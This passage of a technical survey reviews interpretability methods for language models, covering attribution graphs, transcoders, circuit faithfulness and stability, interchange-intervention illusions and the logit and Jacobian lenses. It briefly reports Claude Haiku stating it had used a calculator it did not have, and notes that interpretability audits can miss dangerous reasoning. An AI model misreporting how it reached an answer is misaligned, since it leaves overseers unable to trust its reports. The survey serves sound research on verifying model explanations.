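The team found the circuit for unknown names by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin, and looking at features that were active in at least one of the two. An operator can do the same with other questions, but must first think of a suitable second prompt. There are tens of millions of inactive features, too many to inspect them all. Ameisen and colleagues suggest automating more of the search by switching off active features one at a time and checking which inactive ones become active.

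### Long prompts, long reasoning and unreadable graphs

Lindsey and colleagues had not scaled their method beyond prompts of about a hundred tokens, roughly a short paragraph. This was partly an engineering limit, which later software may relax. But longer prompts also tend to produce more complicated graphs with more steps, and the joint review still listed graphs for prompts of thousands of tokens as an open question.

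Long outputs are also difficult to trace because each graph explains only one output token. In the Dallas example, the token to explain is clearly "Austin", but if a model reaches a bad conclusion over several paragraphs, there may be no single token at which it went wrong. An operator who can't say which token to trace probably needs a different tool or a narrower question.

Prompts that make the model take many internal steps before it writes anything are also hard to trace, because tracing loses information at every step. To see how fast the local replacement model departs from the original, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). But the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably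 over further layers. So a claim that one feature affects another a few layers later deserves more confidence than a claim about a chain through the whole network. A replacement score far below the completeness score is one warning that the chain may be too long.

Some graphs are too complex to read. Published graphs are heavily pruned and already labelled. An unlabelled graph ten times the size can take one of Anthropic's own researchers more than an hour to understand, and graphs for longer prompts may be impossible to understand. The sign of this failure is that the operator still can't state a hypothesis that an intervention could test, even after a lot of labelling.

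Part of this complexity comes from the CLT, whose features are often more specific than the concept the operator has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a "say during" feature that was active on all of them, but found none. Each feature they found covered only some of the prompts, and features in larger CLTs covered fewer. The operator therefore faces a tradeoff, because a larger CLT leaves less of the computation in error nodes but divides what it does explain into more pieces.

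Automated grouping hasn't yet removed the limits on length and difficulty. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tests such a method on Gemma-2 2B. It reports medium confidence in the method for short factual prompts, and low confidence that it extends to long written reasoning, adversarial prompts or larger models.

### When nothing turns up

In most of these failures, the operator can see that the graph is unhelpful. A clean graph that lacks an expected feature is harder to interpret.

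Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the new-line token, before the second line began. They had expected the model to look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" features on the new-line token made the model write a line that ended in "habit". Steering at other positions had no effect on the last word.

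That is good evidence of planning in this poem, but the team found planned-word features in only about half of the poems it investigated. Haiku may not always plan its rhymes, or it may have planned in the other poems too, using representations that the CLT had no features for. The missing features are equally consistent with both explanations.

A test that doesn't depend on the CLT could help tell them apart. For example, an operator could copy the whole activation at the new-line token from one poem into another and see whether the last word changes. If it does, the new-line token probably holds information that the CLT missed.

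The same ambiguity affects conclusions about a model's honesty. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the cosine without suggesting an answer, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have. The graph contained no sign of a calculation, and the model seemed to be guessing, but they could not rule out some computation that the graph had missed, such as a guess informed by which cosine values are most common. Similarly, if a safety audit using their method found no dangerous reasoning, they would treat this as only very modest evidence that the model was safe, since the method could easily have missed it.

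### Circuits that skip steps

A graph can also be readable and nearly free of error nodes but still wrong about the steps the network takes. In 2026 a small group of researchers showed this in a one-week project, using a network simple enough that they knew its circuit in advance.

The network has four inputs, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, each either +1 or −1. It has to decide whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. The researchers set its weights by hand so that it does this in two steps, one in each of its two MLP layers:

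$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In the first step, either $e$ or $f$ equals 1 if $a$ and $b$ differ, and either $g$ or $h$ equals 1 if $c$ and $d$ differ. The second step adds these up, and $i$ is 1 only if both pairs differ. Without the second step, the network can't give the answer.

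The researchers then trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced the outputs of both MLP layers perfectly, but when training penalised active features strongly enough, it used only eight features, all in the first layer. Four of them each responded to one of the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote that answer directly into the second layer's output. The CLT had replaced a two-step computation with a lookup table, so its circuit ran straight from the inputs to the answer. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network recovered the second step, because their first-layer features cannot write to the second layer's output.

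The training formula seems to encourage this shortcut. It penalizes each active feature in a CLT according to the length of all the feature's decoder vectors joined together, so writing to additional layers adds little to the penalty. Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of only 2 (the square root of 4), whereas four separate features, one per layer, would each incur a penalty. The obvious remedy is to penalize each layer separately. The researchers hadn't tried this, and in an informal trial by someone else on Qwen-3, a version of it made little difference to how active features were spread across layers.

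The toy network is weak evidence about language models, because a lookup table for only 16 possible inputs can be small. But the same researchers found signs of the problem in real models. In a CLT they trained on GPT-2 Small, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained in a matching setup had similar numbers at every layer. On several dozen prompts in Gemma-2 2B, features in the first two layers made nearly all the contribution to the top output in the CLT's graphs. With per-layer transcoders, the contribution built up steadily through the network.

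They also closely traced one prompt, the passage in the MIT software licence that reads "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". With per-layer transcoders, features that promoted words about selling combined with features that promoted present-tense verbs in general to produce "sell". The verb features were active on 11 of 20 other prompts containing lists of verbs and on none of 20 controls, and steering them changed "sell" to "selling". The researchers could not find a counterpart to the verb features in the CLT. Its graph led almost directly from the licence's words to the output, as if the model had memorised the text.

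This is suggestive but not conclusive. Nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, so the CLT could be right and the intermediate features could be irrelevant to this prompt. The steering result counts against that, however. Different teams also trained the two sets of Gemma transcoders, so the CLT design may not explain the whole difference.

The finding casts some doubt on the direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" in the Dallas graph, since a CLT that skips steps would create this kind of edge. It doesn't undermine the "Texas" step, which appeared in the CLT's graph and which the interventions confirmed. The replacement score doesn't reveal the problem and may even be higher because of it, since shorter paths have fewer chances to pass through an error node. If a graph shows mostly direct edges from early layers, an operator can build a second graph from per-layer transcoders, where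 these exist, and check whether intermediate steps appear.

### Replications on open models

Several groups have rebuilt the method independently. Besides the *circuit-tracer* library, the joint review covers a library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and a version that the interpretability company Goodfire uses internally. The groups reproduced many of the original findings. Their graphs were generally sensible and contained both expected and unexpected mechanisms, along with parts that nobody could interpret. Most of this work used small models, whose behaviours and mechanisms were often less interesting than Haiku's. The replications are therefore evidence that the method works outside Anthropic, but weaker evidence about how well it works on large models.

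Attribution graphs for addition also show a limitation in how transcoders represent numbers. Other researchers have evidence that transformers arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but the graphs contain no helix. They consist of lookup features for particular combinations of inputs, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. These features may reproduce the right output for every sum and still hide the general rule, because training rewards a transcoder for preserving information but not its geometry.

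Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tested the method on a behaviour that researchers already partly understood. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. They found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote years after it. Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, traced the 1711 sentence, and then checked what the most influential features did for other starting years.

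It found features that clearly related to larger numbers, including one that also responded to dates in Roman numerals. But many didn't behave like the known neurons. The most influential feature for the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60 regardless of the starting year, so it could support 62 even when the starting year was 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 06 to 14 and promoted answers between 10 and about 30. An operator with only the graph would have correctly concluded that GPT-2 was comparing numbers, but could easily have misunderstood how. Goodfire also chose to describe features with clear or interesting interpretations, so they are not a fair sample of the graph.

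In an experiment in the joint review that bears on the 50% figure, the researchers trained a set of GPT-2 transcoders further to bring the full replacement model's predictions closer to the original's. The divergence between the two models' output probabilities fell from 0.33 to 0.20. But the graphs' replacement score dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so a replacement model that imitates the original better doesn't necessarily give better traces.

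### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

People often want to trace a model because it has made a mistake. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether circuits can explain mistakes. It studied circuits made of attention heads and connections, which are meant to explain a behaviour over many prompts, and not attribution graphs for single prompts.

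To test such a circuit, researchers keep its components running and replace everything outside it, for example with average values. They usually check whether the circuit still performs the task about as well as the full model. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the circuit's answer with the model's on each prompt, separating prompts the model got right from those it got wrong. When the model was wrong, a circuit counted as agreeing only if it gave the same wrong answer.

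Their main task uses sentences with two names, one of them repeated, such as "Katie and Vanessa went to the park, and Vanessa gave a bone to". The right answer is the name that appears once, here "Katie". GPT-2 Small picked the wrong name on only 884 of 100,000 test prompts, so a circuit could miss every error and still agree with the model more than 99% of the time. With average values in place of the other components, four circuits gave these results:

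| Circuit | How researchers found it | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference circuit, 26 heads | by hand | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 connections | removing connections that matter little | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 connections | estimating each connection's effect from gradients | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning, 256 to 268 connections | training to match the model's outputs | 98.3% | 11.4% |

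There are only two possible answers, so when the reference circuit fails to reproduce one of GPT-2's errors, it gives the correct name. This happens on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong. The circuit may be a good account of how to do the task, but it omits most of what makes GPT-2 fail at it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, and six combinations of models and tasks from a public benchmark, involving science questions and subtraction. These results were less uniform. On the Python task, one automatically found circuit reproduced 69.4% of errors and 65.6% of correct answers, so circuits don't always reproduce errors less well than correct answers. On hard science questions, Gemma-2 2B was wrong on 38% of the examples the researchers used to extract the circuit. With 1% of the model's connections, the circuit reproduced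 80.3% of the model's correct answers but only 54.4% of its errors, so the rarity of errors can't fully explain the gap.

Part of the gap arises because models tend to make mistakes when two answers have nearly equal scores, and a small inaccuracy in the circuit can then change which one scores higher. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that had equally close scores, the gap shrank or vanished in several of the science settings, but it remained in every circuit they tested on the names task.

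They then tried to repair the reference circuit by restoring attention heads at particular positions. Adding 63 combinations of head and position raised its agreement with the model on the model's errors from 14.2% to 75.1% on fresh prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell only from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reached at most 41.3% on errors. In the test set, the repaired circuit reproduced 137 errors that the original had missed. The researchers could trace 107 of these to information that the added heads took from the object, such as "bone". When they replaced it with the corresponding information for "snack", the circuit went back to the correct name. The object should not affect who receives it, and nobody would have suspected from the original circuit that it did.

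An attribution graph would pass this agreement test automatically, because its error nodes make it reproduce the model's output, right or wrong. The cause of a mistake could still lie in those error nodes or in the nodes that pruning removed. An operator who traces a wrong answer should therefore return to the original model, change the features that seem responsible, and see whether the mistake goes away.

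## Checking whether an explanation is true

A labelled attribution graph and a circuit found by automated search are both claims about how a model works, and most readers have to judge them without redoing the work. Nearly all the research on how to judge such claims concerns circuits for a behaviour over many prompts. Some of it also applies to attribution graphs for single prompts, but a match with the model's output isn't evidence that such a graph is correct, because its error nodes guarantee the match.

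### Does the circuit reproduce the behaviour alone?

The usual measure is faithfulness, which compares the circuit's performance with the full model's after researchers ablate (switch off) everything outside the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, define the score as

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m(C)$ is the circuit's performance, $m(N)$ the full model's, and $m(\varnothing)$ that of the model with every component ablated. Performance here is normally a difference between two logits.

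In the names task, the model has to pick Katie over Vanessa. Suppose the right name leads the wrong one by 4 points in the full model, 3 in the circuit and 1 in the fully ablated model (these numbers are invented). Then $f = (3-1)/(4-1) \approx 0.67$. Dividing 3 by 4 would give 0.75, but that includes the 1-point lead that exists even when no component is working.

The score can also exceed 1. If the circuit leaves out components that push against the right name, the right name's lead might rise to 5 points, for a score of 1.33. This is fine if the aim was to find the parts that help with the task, but a fault if the aim was to explain how the model does it. Mueller and colleagues complain that researchers use one word for both aims, and they propose a score for each. They measure $f$ at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The area under the curve is larger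 when the circuits perform better, while the area between the curve and 1 is larger when they depart further from the full model in either direction.

A circuit's size matters because a circuit that contains the whole model always scores 1. It also helps to compare a circuit with a random one. For the names task in GPT-2 Small, MIB reports an average distance from the full model of 0.75 for random circuits and 0.02 to 0.03 for circuits found by the best methods. For Llama-3.1 8B on the harder of two sets of school science questions, the distance is 0.74 for random circuits and 0.18 for the best method. The best methods are therefore much better than chance on both tasks, but they leave more unexplained on the more realistic one.

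An average can also hide differences between prompts. The circuit's 3-point lead could be 6 points on half of the prompts and zero on the rest. Readers therefore also need to know how well the circuit matches the model on individual prompts, including those the model gets wrong, because many circuits don't reproduce the model's errors.

### Switching off the rest in a different way

The formula doesn't define "switched off", and researchers do it in several ways.

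Zero ablation sets the output of each excluded component to zero. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral for the model. If a component's output is always near 7, later layers may depend on that constant, and removing it can do damage unrelated to the task.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts. This keeps the constant part of the output, but the average may be an activation that no real prompt produces. The third common choice, resampling, swaps in the component's activation from another prompt. The model does produce these activations, but they carry information from the other prompt and may push the model towards a different answer.

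*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) retested the published circuit for the names task and found systematically lower faithfulness with activations swapped in from another prompt than with average activations. The score also changed when the researchers ablated connections instead of whole components. The choice of the other prompt matters too. Mueller and colleagues note that if that prompt replaces a name with a random one, the experiment tests whether the circuit scores the right name above a random name, rather than above the other name in the sentence.

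None of these methods is the single correct one, so a circuit that scores well under all of them is more credible than one that scores well only under the method its discoverers used.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether faithfulness scores at least identify the better of two circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts by how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's. They then counted how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 new prompts. (For one task, completing a year, they counted acceptable answers instead.) They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse on the new prompts.

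They used four language-model tasks: the names task, the year task, Python documentation and acronyms. They also used ten small models built to contain a known circuit. For each task they ran four discovery methods 30 times each. On the language-model tasks, they found these misranking rates among circuits from the same method:

| Discovery method | Swapped-in activations | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
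| EAP (one gradient per connection) | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG (averages several gradients) | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC (removes connections that matter little) | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP (trains a mask over connections) | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The errors counted in the first column were small on average. With swapped-in activations, choosing the wrong circuit of a misranked pair lowered performance by only one or two percentage points, and with 100 test prompts, some differences that small are probably due to chance. Zero ablation can lead to much larger losses. When the researchers made circuits by editing the published one for the year task, the misranking rate rose from 4.4% with swapped-in activations to 53.4% with zeros, and the wrong choice then lowered performance by 25.5 points on average.

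Geng and colleagues always used swapped-in activations to measure performance on the new prompts. This favors swapped-in activations in the table, and part of the higher misranking rates for means and zeros simply reflects the difference between ablation methods. But misranking also occurred when both measurements used swapped-in activations, and it persisted when the researchers replaced their faithfulness score with two common alternatives.

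They attribute this to ablation changing the inputs of the components that remain. One circuit may tolerate the altered inputs better than another without being a better account of the model. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, both on the prompts used to choose which signals to restore and on new ones. In 60 of those cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of excluded connections was enough. They had selected the pairs and tried up to 50 restorations on each, so the result doesn't measure how often altered inputs cause misranking, but it is good evidence that they can.

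### Finding the same circuit again

If a circuit is the model's mechanism for a task, a second search with slightly different prompts should find roughly the same circuit. The usual measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits that have 10 connections each and share 5 have an index of 5/15, or about 0.33.

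Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated such searches on GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B, using the names task, the year task and subject-verb agreement. They varied the prompts in three ways and averaged the results over models and tasks:

| What changed | Overlap between circuits | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
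|---|---|---|
| Prompts redrawn from the same set, with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same generator | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Redrawing the same prompts changes the circuit more than replacing or rewording them because it effectively shrinks the dataset. A redrawn set contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them several times. The result suggests that many published circuits are based on too few prompts.

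Part of the variation is in the model. Méloux and colleagues computed exact effects for GPT-2 Small by running it with each connection altered, and found that a typical connection's effect varied between prompts by about half its average size. The gradient estimates that most automated methods rely on were noisier, and their variation often exceeded the average. When a search ranks connections by such scores and keeps only those above a cutoff, small fluctuations in the scores will produce different circuits.

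A method's settings can also change the explanation it produces. On the year task, the researchers ran seven configurations of these methods on the version of Llama trained to follow instructions. Two of them produced circuits with 28 and 10 connections that shared three connections, an overlap of 0.086. The two circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so neither is a better explanation judged by behaviour alone.

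However, some of these circuits were poor. On the names task, all seven configurations produced circuits of 3 to 12 connections whose output didn't match Llama's on at least 69% of prompts. Such poor circuits are, unsurprisingly, also unstable. A larger circuit might have a stable core, but the Jaccard index counts every connection equally, so it would not reveal that core.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 redrawn datasets. A threshold like this needs a random baseline for comparison. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (July 2026) trained small transformers to choose the next step of a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Repeated searches on one model gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 between the ten highest-scoring groups of connections.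 But random circuits of the same size gave 0.75 to 0.77, so the high overlap is very weak evidence of stability.

Their main comparison was between an ordinary model and one in which 75% of the weights were zero. A high overlap between the ten most important attention heads in each would suggest that the two models share a mechanism. The overlap was 0.666, but mostly because of how the software broke ties. Many heads had tied scores, and the software listed them in a fixed order, so it tended to pick the same ones in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

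Other claims in the same study held up better. The ranking of circuits by size across training conditions stayed the same when the researchers extracted the circuits differently. They also removed the components that appeared in circuits for two-rule proofs but not in those for the single rules. In the sparse model, this reduced accuracy on the two-rule proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%. So a claim that a set of components matters for combining rules can be sound even if the exact list of components is unreliable.

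Searches can also take stability into account from the start. In a 2025 competition based on MIB, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects both improved the circuits, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025). *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) adds a guarantee. Its procedure runs a discovery method on about 1,000 random subsets of the data, deleting each example with probability $p$. It certifies a component as part of the circuit if the component appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, certifies its exclusion if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise abstains.

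The guarantee is that, with 99.9% confidence, a certified decision stays the same under any $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor .$$

The formula holds because a run deletes all $r$ changed examples with probability $p^r$, which leaves the same data as before. The changes can therefore affect at most a share $1 - p^r$ of the votes, and a component that had more than a share $\tau$ of the votes keeps a majority.

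With the default settings for image models, $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the radius is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to only one example. A radius of 59 at the same $\tau$ would require deleting about 99% of the examples in each run, which is feasible only with a large dataset. The method takes only about 2.4 times as much computing as an ordinary search. On three tasks in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary ones with 38% to 75% fewer connections.

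A stable circuit can still be false. Breaking ties in a fixed order, for example, makes a method's choices stable without making them correct. The image results in *Certified Circuits* also call for caution. On a set of difficult photographs, the full model was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, which Anani and colleagues take as a sign that the circuits capture the concept better. But they tested each circuit only on pictures of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that labelled every picture "crocodile" would have scored 100%. Also, a circuit that succeeds where the model nearly always fails can hardly be a faithful account of that model.

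### How much searching came first

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads. An analyst who tests each one at the usual 5% significance level should expect about seven to appear important even if none of them is. Analysts also choose among prompts, layers, metrics and intervention strengths, often after seeing some results, as the Anthropic team did with its intervention layers. Checking the results after every hundred prompts and stopping when they look good can also mislead them.

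Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, adapts statistical methods for this situation. The analyst first declares which population of prompts the claim covers, how the interventions will be chosen, and a score between 0 and 1. The aim is then to estimate the average score over that population. If the analyst fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the estimate is within

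$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true average. For a margin of 0.05 at 95% confidence, this takes 738 tests. To scan all 144 heads safely, the analyst can divide $\delta$ by 144, a standard method called the Bonferroni correction. Each head then needs 1,732 tests for the same margin.

With this formula, the analyst cannot check early and stop. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, intervals that hold at every sample size at once, so the analyst can check as often as desired. In one efficient version, for each candidate value of the average, an imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and makes a series of bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. So the analyst can rule out a value as soon as the gambler betting against it has 20 units.

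On the names task in GPT-2 Small, Asiaee copied the activations of 13 heads from normal prompts into corrupted ones. This restored an average of 97.2% of the model's preference for the right name. The betting method needed 102 tests to show that the true average was at least 90%, and a simpler confidence sequence needed 1,875.

The guarantee assumes that the analyst draws prompts independently from the declared population. The analyst may steer later interventions towards likely failures, provided that the calculation reweights the results to correct for this. But the guarantee applies only to the declared interventions. In an experiment on a network that recognises handwritten digits, several simplified versions provably matched the network at least 90% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but none did when the chance was 50%.

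The guarantee also doesn't show that the explanation is right. Three heads alone restored 96.4% on the names task, almost as much as all 13, so a high certified score doesn't identify the circuit. The score counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which hides overshooting. Asiaee states that the method only estimates a chosen quantity, and that choosing a quantity that captures the mechanism is a separate problem.

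The Bonferroni correction also requires a complete count of the candidates. An automated search considers too many circuits to list, and people forget the ideas they abandoned. It is simpler to finish the search, choose one circuit and one test, and then run that test on fresh prompts. This makes the correction unnecessary, because only one hypothesis is being tested.

### When a patched direction misleads

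Testing on fresh prompts doesn't catch every false explanation. Researchers sometimes copy only the part of an activation that lies along one direction from one run to another, rather than the whole activation. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a direction by training it to change the output as desired. Even if the direction works, the model may not store the concept there.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how this conclusion can be wrong. In its simplest example, a network turns an input $x$ into three hidden units with values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is therefore $x$, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while the second could affect the output but is dormant, because its value is always zero.

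Now copy the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to

$$(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1),$$

and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. This is exactly the output for input 5, although the unit that normally carries the information hasn't changed. The patch has read the difference between the inputs from the disconnected unit and written it into the dormant one. It works for every pair of inputs, so no number of new examples would reveal the problem. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

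They report a similar case in GPT-2 Small, in an MLP layer that contributes very little to the names task. Patching a trained direction there reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the layer's whole activation slightly increased it. To detect such cases, they remove the part of the direction that later weights map to zero and patch again with the rest. If most of the effect disappears, the direction is suspect. They also used DAS to find a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further experiments supported that direction, so they don't reject DAS as a whole.

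Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that good directions also fail the proposed check. For example, the third unit is the obvious correct direction in the small network, but when they removed the part of it that later weights ignore, only 20% of the effect remained, and the output was 1.8 instead of 5.

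The result in this example depends on leaving the remaining part at its reduced length. Scaling that part back up to length one restores the full effect. But the same is true of the supposedly illusory direction, so the small network can't settle whether the check works.

Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is stronger. The trained directions in MLP layers made the model give the intended answer on at most 4.2% of prompts, though GPT-2 solves the task 91.6% of the time. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. On that view, a partial shift in scores is weak evidence, but the result doesn't show that a direction with high accuracy would be illusory.

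In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (November 2026) proposed a comparison that both sides could use. They compared the effect of a trained direction with the effect of copying the entire activation at the same location. Copying the entire activation involves no training, so its effect shows what the network itself transmits there. A trained direction is only part of that activation, but it often has a larger effect. For small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

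On film reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a DAS direction in the final activation changed the output about three times as much as copying the whole activation. At the word "cherished" in layer 10, the ratio was 8.5, and most of the trained direction's effect vanished when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention patterns fixed. Standard DAS training keeps rewarding a larger effect. Most of the excess disappeared when they instead trained directions to match the network's own effect. The excess therefore came largely from the training objective.

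A large effect alone is therefore poor evidence that a direction is the right one. This also matters when comparing tools. In MIB, DAS is the best method for locating concepts, while SAE features do no better than single neurons. MIB mostly scores methods by how often the patched model gives the intended answer, which limits the benefit of an oversized effect but may not remove it.

The earlier dispute shows the limits of this comparison. In the three-unit network, the misleading direction has the same effect as copying the whole activation, so it would pass. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a larger effect than copying the whole activation, so it would raise a warning. An operator still has to find out which later components read the direction and whether they use it in normal runs.

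### A checklist

- Ask for the faithfulness formula, the circuit's size, and the score of a random circuit of that size.
- Check agreement with the model prompt by prompt, including on the model's errors.
- Look for results with at least two ways of ablating the rest, preferably including swapped-in activations.
- Look for the overlap between circuits from redrawn and paraphrased prompts, with a random baseline and the rule for breaking ties.
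- Find out how many circuits, layers, metrics and settings the analyst tried, and whether the final test used fresh prompts.
- If the claim rests on a trained direction, compare its effect with that of copying the whole activation at the same place.
- Read any certificate for what it covers, such as the number of dataset edits or the declared interventions.

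## Reading activations as text

Operators tracing a prompt spend much of their time working out what numbered features stand for. Several tools skip this step and turn an activation directly into words. The simplest produce a ranked list of tokens, while others answer questions about an activation or write paragraphs describing it. Freer output is easier to read but leaves more room for statements that don't come from the activation.

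### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to an activation $h_\ell$ from a middle layer:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\, \mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

Here $W_U$ is the model's own scoring matrix. The lens needs no training and very little computation, but it relies on a direction meaning the same thing in every layer. This is often false in early layers, and the top tokens make no sense there.

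The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, replaces this assumption with a measurement. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measured how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ alters the final-layer activation at the same position or a later one, $t'$. A matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian, describes this effect for one pair of positions in one prompt. The lens uses the average:

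$$J_\ell = \underset{p,\;t,\;t'\ge t}{\mathrm{average}}\;\; \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

Here $L$ is the last layer, and the average covers all source positions $t$, all positions $t'$ from the source onwards, and 1,000 prompts $p$ of ordinary text. To read an activation, the researcher multiplies it by $J_\ell$ and then applies the model's usual scoring step. The highest-scoring tokens are those the activation tends to make the model produce, now or later.

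Averaging separates what an activation represents from how one prompt uses it. In a question about legs, for example, a "spider" direction might mainly raise the score of "eight". Over many texts, few of which are about legs, its general tendency to promote the word "spider" should dominate. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* introduces the tool with a question about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, which the model Qwen answers without writing the intermediate step. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output.

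The standard lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it shows only the next word. It also lists words without grammar, so if "reward" and "bias" both rank highly, the operator still has to work out how they are related.

Outside results are mixed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the older logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. GPT-2 is far smaller than Sonnet 4.5, so the J-lens may work only in more capable models. Neel Nanda reproduced some of the original findings on an open-weight model, in one of the invited commentaries by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, also written at Anthropic's request, predicts that the J-lens will be useful but limited,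 mainly as a way to suggest hypotheses about odd behaviour.

The J++ lens revises how the J-lens takes its average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some source positions contribute very noisy derivatives, and the J-lens weights every position equally. As an invented example, if 2% of positions had derivatives 100 times as large as the rest, they would supply about two thirds of the total.

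The J++ lens therefore sorts the activations at each layer into clusters and computes a separate Jacobian $J_\ell^{(c)}$ for each cluster $c$. It combines them with learned weights:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_c w_c\, J_\ell^{(c)}.$$

Weighting each cluster by its share of positions would reproduce the original lens. In practice, the learned weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer, so an operator uses it exactly like the original. The revision also computes the derivatives differently and filters out spurious tokens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that it shows intermediate steps of reasoning more reliably than the J-lens, though they present this work as preliminary.

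### Models that answer questions about activations

A list of tokens can't express a thought like "the user is probably not a native English speaker". Researchers get sentences by giving the activation to a second language model. One early method, Patchscopes, inserts the activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is" and lets the second model continue. It needs no training when the two models are copies of each other.

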